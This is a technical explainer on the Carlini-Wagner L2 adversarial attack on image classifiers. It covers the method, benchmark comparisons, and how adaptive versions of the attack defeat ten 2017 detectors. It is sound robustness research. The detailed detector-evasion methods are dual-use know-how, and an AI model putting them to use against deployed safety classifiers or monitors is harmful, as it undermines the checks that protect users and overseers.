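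This account fits loss 4 well. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, but it doesn't hold for the ordinary targeted form, −log F_t, because taking the logarithm cancels the tiny factor. With two classes, the gradient is the gradient of the logit margin multiplied by (1 − F_t), which is nearly 1 at the original image and 1/2 at the boundary.

Cross-entropy has a different drawback: it keeps falling after the target has won. In the two-pixel example, the objective would be

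$$s^2 + c \cdot \log\big(1 + e^{1.5 - 5s}\big)$$

Its minimum lies on the boundary only when c is exactly 0.24. With c = 1, the image moves 0.55, almost twice as far as necessary, whereas with loss 6 it still moves only 0.3. A careful search over c would remove most of this overshoot. Carlini and Wagner searched over c for every loss, so overshoot may not explain the whole difference between 4.35 and 3.47.

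### Keeping pixel values valid

L-BFGS can keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by itself, but most other optimisers can't, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing the limits.

- **Projected gradient descent** takes an ordinary step and then moves any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. This interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the image they continue from isn't the one they computed.
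- **Clipped gradient descent** lets the values go out of range but clips them before passing the image to the network. If a value rises well above 1, small changes to it no longer affect f. That part of the gradient is zero, and the optimiser can't tell whether lowering the value would help.
- **Change of variables** replaces each pixel value with a function that can't leave the range.

The attack uses the third method. It introduces a new variable w for each pixel value and sets

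$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. The optimiser can change w freely, and the full problem becomes

$$\min_{w} \; \big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

In the two-pixel example, the values 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to w = 0.203 and w = 0.424. To get the gradient for w, the attack multiplies the gradient for each pixel value by the slope of the substitution, 2x′(1 − x′). The slope is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 for a value of 0.99, and zero for pure black or white.

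Pure black and white correspond to infinite values of w, and most of an MNIST digit is pure black background. Carlini's program avoids this problem by shrinking the pixel range by a factor of 0.9999995 before the conversion, which puts a white pixel at about w = 7.6, where the slope is only about 0.0000005. Baidu (2019) notes in a reimplementation that, as a side effect, converting the original image to w and back doesn't reproduce it exactly. Both programs measure distances from the converted version.

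For the best losses, the choice among the three methods affected the distances much less than the choice of loss did. The substitution has the practical advantage of working with any optimiser.

### The optimiser

Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. For each variable, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by a learning rate, 0.01 in Carlini's program. A variable whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by about 0.01 per step, whether the gradient is large or small. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) suggests this may have been the first attack to use Adam explicitly.

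At the start of the two-pixel example, the gradient of the distance term is zero, and the gradient of the other term with respect to w is (1.92c, 1.26c). Plain gradient descent would change the first variable about one and a half times as much as the second. Adam's first step lowers both by 0.01, which darkens the pixels by 0.0048 and 0.0042. The path is no longer a straight line, but the minimum is in the same place.

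This also helps with pixels that begin near black or white. Adam needs at least 530 steps to lower a white pixel's w from 7.6 to 2.3, where the pixel's value is 0.99. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate would barely move w, because the slope is so small.

Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found adversarial examples as good as Adam's, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 iterations, but they ran it for 10,000 at each value of c.

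### Starting again from other points

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They draw the points uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. An early version of the paper reports that this reduced the distances to the adversarial examples by 12% on average.

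These random starting points are almost all about as far from the original image as the best adversarial example, although the paper describes them as close to the original. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. Starting from these points varies the direction from which the search approaches but hardly ever tests the region close to the image.

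Carlini's program starts every attempt from the unaltered image, so a researcher who runs it with the default settings gets the attack without random restarts.

### Rounding to 256 levels

Carlini and Wagner first solve the problem with continuous pixel values and then round each value to the nearest of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

Rounding can undo an attack that stops at the boundary. In the two-pixel example, (0.36, 0.52) corresponds to levels of 91.8 and 132.6, which round to 92 and 133. This makes g equal to 0.008, so the image returns to its original class. Lowering the second pixel by one level, to 132, makes g equal to −0.004 and restores the target label, at a distance of 0.301 instead of 0.3.

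When rounding spoils an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time by whole levels. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which made little difference for larger perturbations. A fast gradient sign attack might shift every value by 0.1, or about 25 levels, and rounding rarely affects whether it succeeds. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations can be smaller than one level per value. The success rates in the 2016 paper include the rounding step, but Carlini's L2 program returns unrounded values, so users who want a valid image file have to round the values and recheck the label themselves.

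### The confidence parameter

With κ above zero, f keeps falling after the target ties, until the target leads by κ. In the two-pixel example with κ = 1, g has to go from 1.5 to −1, a change of 2.5, so the distance is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and the image ends at (0.2, 0.4). For any linear classifier, the distance is the original margin plus κ, divided by the length of the weights. The smallest c that works also rises, from 0.12 to 0.2 in the two-pixel example.

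Programs often compute the loss as the larger of zero and the target's deficit plus κ, which adds κ to f everywhere and doesn't change the solution. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) defines confidence as the margin between logits that the attack needs to succeed. Carlini's program applies the same test by subtracting κ from the target's logit and counting the attempt as a success only if the target's logit is still the largest.

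κ can also be set too high for any image to reach. In the two-pixel example, the lowest possible g is −3, when both pixels are black, so an attack with κ = 4 would always fail even though adversarial examples exist. When no attempt succeeds, Carlini's program returns a uniform mid-grey image. An evaluator who averaged the distances without checking the labels would include the distance to that grey image.

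Carlini and Wagner introduced κ to make adversarial examples transfer. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the adversarial examples on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20 and then stayed close to 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. An attacker could therefore defeat the distilled network without computing its gradients.

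Values of κ aren't comparable across networks, because κ is in the same units as the logits. On a network with logits 100 times larger and the same decision boundary, κ = 20 would require the same extra distance as κ = 0.2 on the original. Comparing κ with the margins of natural images on the same network gives a better idea of whether it is high.

### The untargeted form

To accept any wrong label, the attacker replaces the target's deficit with the lead of the original class y. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a library of attacks, gives the formula as

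$$f(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Nothing else in the algorithm changes. The inner maximum now selects the wrong class with the highest current logit, and this class can change during the search.

The class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. In the earlier DeepFool example, dog had the second-highest logit, but its boundary was 0.4 away, while frog's was 0.3 away. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack would start with dog because its loss compares logits, and it could end with a perturbation of size 0.4. Running the targeted attack on both classes and keeping the smaller perturbation would give 0.3. Carlini and Wagner say the untargeted form is often less accurate, and this is one way that can happen.

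### What the algorithm does not guarantee

Like the earlier attacks, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance, and its algorithm doesn't guarantee that this bound is close to the minimum.

An exact solution of the penalty problem with f = 0 is also the closest adversarial example, so replacing the constraint with a penalty doesn't by itself introduce an error. But a neural network makes f non-convex, and Adam may converge to a local minimum instead of the global one. Suppose the classifier in the two-pixel example also assigned the target class to a small region only 0.1 away, in the opposite direction, with no slope leading towards it. The gradient at x would be unchanged, so the attack would still follow it to the boundary at 0.3 and return a distance three times too large. A random restart might find the region in two dimensions, but almost certainly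 wouldn't in 784.

The search over c has a similar limitation. Bisection reliably finds the threshold if the minimisation is exact, because raising c then never turns a success into a failure. But an attempt can also fail because Adam got stuck, in which case the program treats that c as too small and tests only larger values from then on.

How close the attack comes to the minimum also depends on how much it searches, which varies widely between implementations. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), a study of defences that choose among several networks at random, calls the optimisation problem "very challenging" but allows only 50 iterations for each c. According to its documentation, Torchattacks omits the search over c because it takes too long.

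| Program or study | Values of c | Iterations per value | Most iterations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9, starting at 0.001 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Baidu | 5, starting at 0.01 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* | 9, starting at 0.001 | 50 | 450 |
| Torchattacks | 1, fixed at 1 | 50 | 50 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can change each w by only about 0.5 in 50 iterations, which is enough to move a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.73. A white pixel that started at w = 7.6 would still be white to six decimal places, so a short run on MNIST can barely change the background. A fixed c can also make the network appear more robust than it is, because the attack fails on any image that needs a higher value.

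The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library, keeps the search over c but replaces the Adam optimiser with gradient descent using a line search, which adjusts the length of each step.

To compare the attack with others that have a fixed limit ε, researchers sometimes shrink its perturbation to fit within ε. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* calls this a common workaround. With κ = 0, shrinking the perturbation usually turns a success into a failure, because the example had only just crossed the boundary and goes back over it. In the two-pixel example, cutting the change from 0.3 to 0.25 restores the original label.

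These differences matter because the attack is still a standard test. *QShield* (2026), which proposes protecting networks with quantum circuits, calls it highly recommended as a primary method for evaluating defences. A result labelled "C&W" may come from 90,000 iterations or from 50, and the shorter search is more likely to overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

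## How small the perturbations are and how close to the minimum, 2016 to 2026

### The distances in the 2016 paper

Carlini and Wagner tested the finished L2 attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. It found an adversarial example every time. That success rate means little by itself, because they counted any image with the target label as a success, however large the change. The average distances tell more:

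| Dataset | Target class | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner change per value, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 1.36 | 2.11 | 12 |
| MNIST | random | 1.76 | – | 16 |
| MNIST | hardest | 2.60 | – | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.33 | – | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 0.51 | – | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | any (untargeted) | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
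| ImageNet | random | 0.96 | – | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | least likely | 2.22 | – | 1.1 |

The last column gives the root-mean-square change, which is the distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, then multiplied by 255. Carlini and Wagner could tell almost none of the altered MNIST digits from the originals by eye, even though the change was 16 steps per value. One exception was a 7 that the attack had turned into a 6. They could not see the change in any of their CIFAR-10 examples.

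DeepFool needed about 1.6 times the distance of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on MNIST, 2.8 times on ImageNet and 5 times on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the improvement from their L0 and L2 attacks as a factor of 2 to 10, but the L2 improvement on MNIST was smaller than that. Their attack also used more computation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their figure for the easiest class comes from attacking all nine wrong classes and keeping the closest result, whereas DeepFool runs once. They estimated that their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

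The distance depends on the network as well as the attack. Szegedy and colleagues reported average distances of about 1.6 and 1.8 on MNIST with the older L-BFGS search, close to the 1.76 here, but they attacked much simpler networks. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2016 paper was only 80% accurate. If the average counted the images it already misclassified as zeros, the average easiest-class distance for the other 80% was about 0.21 instead of 0.17.

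Rounding is a bigger problem on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. An untargeted ImageNet perturbation of 0.16 steps per value, if spread evenly, would be rounded away when the image is saved. An image file at distance 0.32 can differ from the original by one step in at most about 6,700 of its 268,203 values, or 2.5%. On CIFAR-10, rounding typically moves a value by about 0.3 steps, compared with a perturbation of 1.5 steps.

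### Distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then trained networks with defensive distillation at T = 100, the setting at which Papernot and colleagues' own attack had almost always failed on MNIST. The L2 attack still succeeded every time, although the average distances were larger:

| Dataset and target | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
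| MNIST, hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST, where the random-target distance rose by a quarter. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose substantially, by about 80%, but it started so low that the increase gives little protection. The typical change per value is still less than three brightness steps.

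Carlini and Wagner tested whether the temperature was responsible by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacking each one. With the older saliency-map attack, the success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05. If a high temperature had pushed the decision boundary away from the images, the distances should have grown with the temperature. The larger distances on the distilled networks must therefore have another cause, at least on MNIST. Training on soft labels may have contributed, as may chance, since two networks trained separately rarely have the same boundary.

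### Comparison with a proven minimum

Every distance in these tables is an upper bound on the true minimum. Measuring how far an attack lands above the minimum requires either the exact minimum or a lower bound, and both are hard to get. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that finding the minimum is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. For some kinds of network, an exact solver can find the minimum by treating the problem as a mixed-integer program, but this takes too much computation for large networks with ordinary training.

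CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It samples the gradient of the margin at random points around an image, estimates the gradient's maximum length in that region, and divides the margin by that length. If the estimated length were exact, no adversarial example could be closer than the score. But sampling can miss the steepest places and make the score too high, so the score is not a guaranteed bound. Even an exact calculation could give a distance well below the true minimum, because it assumes that the margin falls at its fastest rate all the way to the boundary. A gap between a CLEVER score and a Carlini-Wagner distance may therefore come from an inaccurate score or from the attack failing to find the nearest adversarial example.

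Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found the minimum distortion to within 0.001 by using a very small network, with three layers of 24 neurons, that labelled 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Their solver, Reluplex, takes a network, an image and a distance, and either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. They started from a Carlini-Wagner example and narrowed the range by bisection. They did this for ten digits with nine target classes each, on an ordinary network and on one trained with adversarial examples.

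The solver encodes distance limits as linear constraints and simple on-off units. This works for L∞ and L1, but the L2 ball is round and doesn't fit that form. Carlini and colleagues therefore adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the other two norms, and their results don't directly measure the L2 attack:

| Network and norm | Cases solved, of 90 | Attack's mean distance | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
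|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

They left the ordinary network in L1 out of their conclusions because the solver finished only 6 cases. The 38 solved L∞ cases on the ordinary network may not be typical either. The attack's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases, so it must have averaged about 0.078 over the 52 unsolved ones, nearly twice the mean for the solved cases. The gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum is unknown for the unsolved cases.

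The averages also hide many cases where the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, even on this tiny network. On the adversarially trained network, the proven L∞ minima for a digit 9 were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results. Carlini and colleagues traced these failures to local minima, where gradient descent had started in the wrong direction. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Random starting steps didn't help much, which suggests that the random restarts in the 2016 attack may not either.

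An error of this kind matters less when researchers compare two networks. On the 35 L∞ cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's estimates rose by a similar factor, 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18, because it overestimated both distances by a similar proportion. No comparable proven figure exists for L2, and the best evidence comes from comparing attacks with one another.

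### Search effort

Each step of the attack needs two passes through the network, one forwards to compute the logits and one backwards to compute the gradient. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the trade-off constant c and ran 10,000 steps for each, for a total of 400,000 passes per image. Carlini's released program tries nine values of c and uses up to 180,000 passes per image.

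Much of this effort goes into finding c. Carlini and Wagner compared their rule of taking the smallest successful c with using the best c they could find. The rule's distance was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. The gap varies a good deal between images, and it is measured against the same attack with a better c, not against the true minimum.

With only a few hundred steps, as in some later programs and studies, the attack may find no adversarial example. It may also cross the decision boundary farther from the original image than necessary and stop before the distance term has reduced the perturbation. The perturbation is then larger than a longer run would find, and a detector may catch it for that reason.

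### Cheaper searches

Several later attacks look for the same minimum without running a separate search for each value of c. The simplest to describe is DDN, short for "decoupling direction and norm", from the 2018 paper of that name. It keeps a direction and a radius and updates them separately. Let x′ₖ be the current image, δₖ the current direction vector, εₖ the radius, and g the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the original label. An untargeted step is

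$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_k & \text{if the network mislabels } x'_k\\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$x'_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \epsilon_{k+1}\,\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\|\delta_{k+1}\|_2}\right)$$

The first line turns the perturbation's direction towards a higher loss. Dividing g by its length makes the step size independent of the gradient's size. The second line shrinks the radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure, usually by γ = 5%. The third puts the new image at that radius, unless clipping changes the distance. The attack keeps the closest adversarial example it has found, and the step length α shrinks during the run so that the direction stabilizes.

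In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the boundary is 0.3 away. The gradient always points in the same direction there, so only the radius changes. Starting from 0.4, DDN shrinks the radius by 5% per step through 0.38, 0.361, 0.343 and 0.326 to 0.310, and the attack succeeds at each of these radii. At 0.294 it fails, so DDN enlarges the radius to 0.309, where it succeeds. One shrinking and one enlarging step together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radii slowly decrease. After 29 steps, the best distance is 0.3004. This takes 29 gradients and does not require a value for c.

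FMN ("fast minimum-norm") also adjusts a radius, but it uses the size of the best perturbation found so far. The radius shrinks towards that size after a success and grows after a failure (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). The adjustments get smaller during the run, so the radius doesn't keep swinging by 5% as it does in DDN.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is closer to DeepFool. It approximates the boundary as flat and moves to the nearest point on it, but unlike DeepFool, it accounts for the limits on pixel values when calculating that point. It also biases each move towards the original image and steps back towards that image after crossing the boundary.

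ALMA, from the 2020 paper on augmented Lagrangian attacks, keeps the penalty of the Carlini-Wagner attack but adjusts its weight at every step of a single run. The weight rises while the network still gives the correct label and falls once the image has crossed the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs thousands of steps with one value of the weight, c, before checking whether it was too small.

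### AttackBench

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes per image, or about 1,000 ordinary steps. They tested only untargeted attacks. For each image, they recorded the smallest distance any attack found, and they scored each attack by how close it came to these distances.

The score uses the curve of robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly when the attack may change them by up to ε. Let A be the area under an attack's curve, A* the area under the curve for the best results of all the attacks, ρ₀ the accuracy on natural images, and ε₀ the distance at which the best curve reaches zero. Then

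$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero. Suppose a network labels three images correctly and the best distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, while an attack finds 0.11, 0.22 and 0.66. Here ε₀ is 0.6, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.31, so the attack scores 0.29/0.30, or 96.7%, even though each of its distances is 10% above the best. The best result in the collection may itself be above the true minimum.

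The benchmark runs the Carlini-Wagner attack for far fewer steps than its inventors did. Most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the runs to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. That is 200 times fewer than in the 2016 loss comparison. Split evenly over nine values of c, it would leave about 110 steps for each.

The table below gives the L2 scores, in per cent, on the five CIFAR-10 networks. "AdvLib" is the Adversarial Library, and "ART" is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The columns after DDN are all versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

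| Network | DDN (Foolbox) | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 97.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
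| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 |
| Average | 92.9 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

DDN and APGD share first place with a score of 92.9%. Cinà and colleagues adapted APGD to search for the minimum perturbation instead of working within a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack is not in the top five, and the published ranking does not include an overall place for it. Averaging the scores across the five networks and counting only the best version of each attack puts Carlini-Wagner ninth of 15.

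The attack comes closer to the best score on some networks than it does on average. On the undefended network, three of its five versions are within about three points of the best attack, which scores 98.9%. Most of its shortfall comes from the network with the certified defence, where the AdvLib version found adversarial examples for only 88% of images. Some newer attacks do much worse than Carlini-Wagner on the network that obscures its gradients. ALMA scores 37.6% there and the AdvLib version of FAB scores 1.2%, compared with 79.0% for the AdvLib version of Carlini-Wagner. An evaluator who replaced Carlini-Wagner with FAB alone would have greatly overestimated that defence.

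The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The Torchattacks version scores 65.3% on the undefended network, about 30 points below three others. It keeps c fixed and used only about 200 of its 1,000 possible steps on that network. On the last network in the table, it found adversarial examples for 73% of images, while three other versions found them for at least 99%. This fits the earlier observation that adversarially trained networks often need a larger c. The ART version also ran short of steps. On the undefended network, it averaged about 1,520 backward passes and only 475 forward ones, which left it with perhaps half as many steps as a version that uses one of each per step.

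Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, as DDN does, or project it in a similar way. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size, and only a few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses Adam with a fixed learning rate, which works when it can take 10,000 steps but is less suited to a short run.

### Combining attacks

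No attack in the benchmark found the smallest perturbation for every image, so a combination should do better than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination for a given number of passes. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, building the combinations on 17 and testing them on the other 13.

The study's L2 pool contains DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and a new version of APGD that looks for the minimum in a single run. PDGD and PDPGD are primal-dual methods, which adjust the image and the weight on misclassification together. The Carlini-Wagner attack is not in the pool, so the study gives no score for it. The pool also includes runs of each attack aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts.

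The procedure starts with no attacks. At each stage it compares the gains from giving each attack in the pool more passes, up to 1,000 per run, and makes the change that raises average optimality most per additional pass. It stops when it has used the whole budget or when no change raises the average. Optimality is AttackBench's index, measured here against the best results from this smaller pool.

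On the 13 test networks, the combination's average L2 score rose from 98.8% with 4,000 passes to 99.6% with 12,000. AutoAttack, the usual standard for such evaluations, averages 97.1% on the same networks, and the combination with 12,000 passes scored higher on 12 of them. AutoAttack runs FAB, two versions of APGD and a random search called Square, and it normally reports robust accuracy at a single distance. At an L2 distance of 3.0, one ImageNet network's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

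In the largest L2 combination, the procedure assigned 4,000 of the 12,000 passes to random restarts, 4,700 to runs aimed at particular wrong classes, and only 3,300 to ordinary single runs of ALMA, PDGD and APGD. This allocation supports two features of the 2016 attack that many programs leave out: random restarts and attacking each wrong class separately. It differs from the exact-solver study, in which random starts made little difference, although that study used one tiny network and other norms. The largest combination does not include DDN, even though DDN ranked first in AttackBench. A good attack adds little to a combination if the others already find similar perturbations.

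Minimum-distance attacks have another advantage for comparing defences, because one run gives the robust accuracy at every distance. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack's results at different L2 limits, 17 moved by at least five places. More search can only lower a network's measured robust accuracy, so if a new defence looks worse after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, an evaluator can reject it without running the remaining passes.

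These scores are relative to a pool of attacks that all have full access to the network's gradients, and Scionis and colleagues caution that the scores may be inaccurate for defences that hide those gradients. The comparison also didn't include a full Carlini-Wagner search, which might find closer examples on some images despite the 99.6% figure.

### Whether to use the attack now

The Carlini-Wagner attack is no longer the best first choice for measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With 1,000 steps, DDN finds smaller perturbations on average, and combining attacks is safer than relying on any single one. The Carlini-Wagner attack is still worth including when a defence may interfere with gradients, because ALMA and FAB can fail badly against such defences.

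The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack remains useful for testing detectors. Its κ sets the margin of the adversarial example directly, which DDN and FMN don't do, and an attacker can add further terms to its objective. A full search over c also allows comparison with results published since 2016. In such tests, the number of values of c, the steps for each, the success rate and the mean distance matter as much as the attack's name. For example, a mean distance of 1.0 for random targets on an undefended CIFAR-10 network would be three times the 2016 figure, most likely because the search was too short.

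## Ten detectors tested in 2017

### Why small changes can escape detection

A detector turns an input into a score s(x) and compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the score changes by at most L for each unit of L2 distance. A perturbation δ can then move it by no more than L times the size of δ:

$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)| \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Natural inputs also have different scores. If they vary by much more than L‖δ‖, no threshold will separate them well from adversarial ones.

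The average brightness of a picture with n pixel values has a Lipschitz constant L of 1/√n, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of size 0.33, the 2016 average for random targets, can therefore shift the average brightness by at most 0.006, or 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps. If the average brightness of natural pictures were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 steps, a detector based on it would have an AUROC of only about 51%, even if every perturbation caused the full shift in the same direction.

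The bound protects an attacker much less when natural inputs hardly vary. If a pixel is black in every natural image, its brightness has an L of 1 and no natural variation, so even a tiny change stands out. A detector can also reduce natural variation by averaging scores over many inputs. The average over 100 inputs varies a tenth as much as a single score, but if all 100 are adversarial, it shifts as far as a single score does.

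The bound is also weak when L is large, as it can be for values computed inside a neural network. If a picture has a margin of 2 and reaches the decision boundary at a distance of 0.36, the margin has an L of at least 2/0.36, or about 5.5, which is 300 times the L of average brightness. Several layers together can magnify a change far more than one can. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the limit for all ten is a factor of 1,024. A detector that uses these deep features may therefore measure a large change when the pixels have barely changed. But an attacker who knows which features the detector uses can exploit the same sensitivity to adjust them.

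### The tests and their results

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested detectors that used both pixels and deep features. They ran the targeted L2 attack against the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Seven of the ten had no public code, so they rebuilt those. Against networks without a detector, the attack's mean distance was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives the results for the zero-knowledge attack, which ignores the detector, and for the adaptive attack, which is designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. Arrows show how the mean distance changed. Some detection rates are listed without a false-positive rate because the study doesn't give one.

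| Detector | What it checks | Zero-knowledge attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | pixels, with a trained network | MNIST: 98.5% caught; CIFAR-10: 70% at 40% false positives | always succeeds; MNIST 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong | pixels, with a trained network | MNIST: 98% caught; CIFAR-10: as for Grosse | always succeeds; MNIST 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen | inner layers, with a trained network | CIFAR-10: 81% at 28% false positives | succeeds; CIFAR-10 0.169 → 0.227 |
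| Hendrycks and Gimpel | principal components of the pixels | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | succeeds; no distance given |
| Bhagoji | only the main principal components | no separate test | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Li, hidden layers | principal components of inner layers | first stage: MNIST 62% at 37% false positives; CIFAR-10 56% at 40% | no test |
| Grosse, maximum mean discrepancy | whole sets of images | fails on both datasets | no test |
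| Feinman, kernel density | last hidden layer | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | succeeds; MNIST 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Feinman, dropout | agreement between randomised networks | MNIST: 75% caught; CIFAR-10: 95% | 98% succeed; MNIST 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10 about five times larger, at 1.1 |
| Li, mean blur | label after blurring | MNIST: 80% lose the wrong label | succeeds; no increase in distance |

### Trained detectors

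Kathrin Grosse and colleagues give the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. They train an ordinary classifier, make an adversarial example from every training image, and train a new classifier on both sets, with the adversarial examples labelled as the extra class. Zhitao Gong and colleagues keep the original classifier and train a second network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues also train a second network, but its input is the output of the classifier's inner layers instead of the pixels.

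All three detectors did very well against fast gradient sign and the saliency-map attack, JSMA. The Metzen detector caught 99% of those examples. Against the L2 attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of natural images. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real. They found the detector hard to train and very sensitive to its settings, so a better version may be possible.

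The Grosse and Gong detectors did well on MNIST after training on examples from the L2 attack. They could also detect targeted examples after training only on untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, they detected 70% of adversarial examples but also flagged 40% of natural images. Neither Grosse's group nor Gong's had claimed that its method worked on CIFAR-10.

The ordinary L2 attack serves as the adaptive attack on the Grosse detector. The detector and the classifier are a single network, so an adversarial example that is classified as its target class has also avoided the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, at a mean distance only 10% greater than before.

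Gong's and Metzen's detectors are separate networks, so the attack has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one artificial classifier. Let Z_F be the classifier's logits for N classes, and let Z_D be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector considers the input adversarial. The combined classifier, G, keeps those N logits as its first N outputs and adds one more:

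$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{1\le k\le N} Z_{F,k}(x)$$

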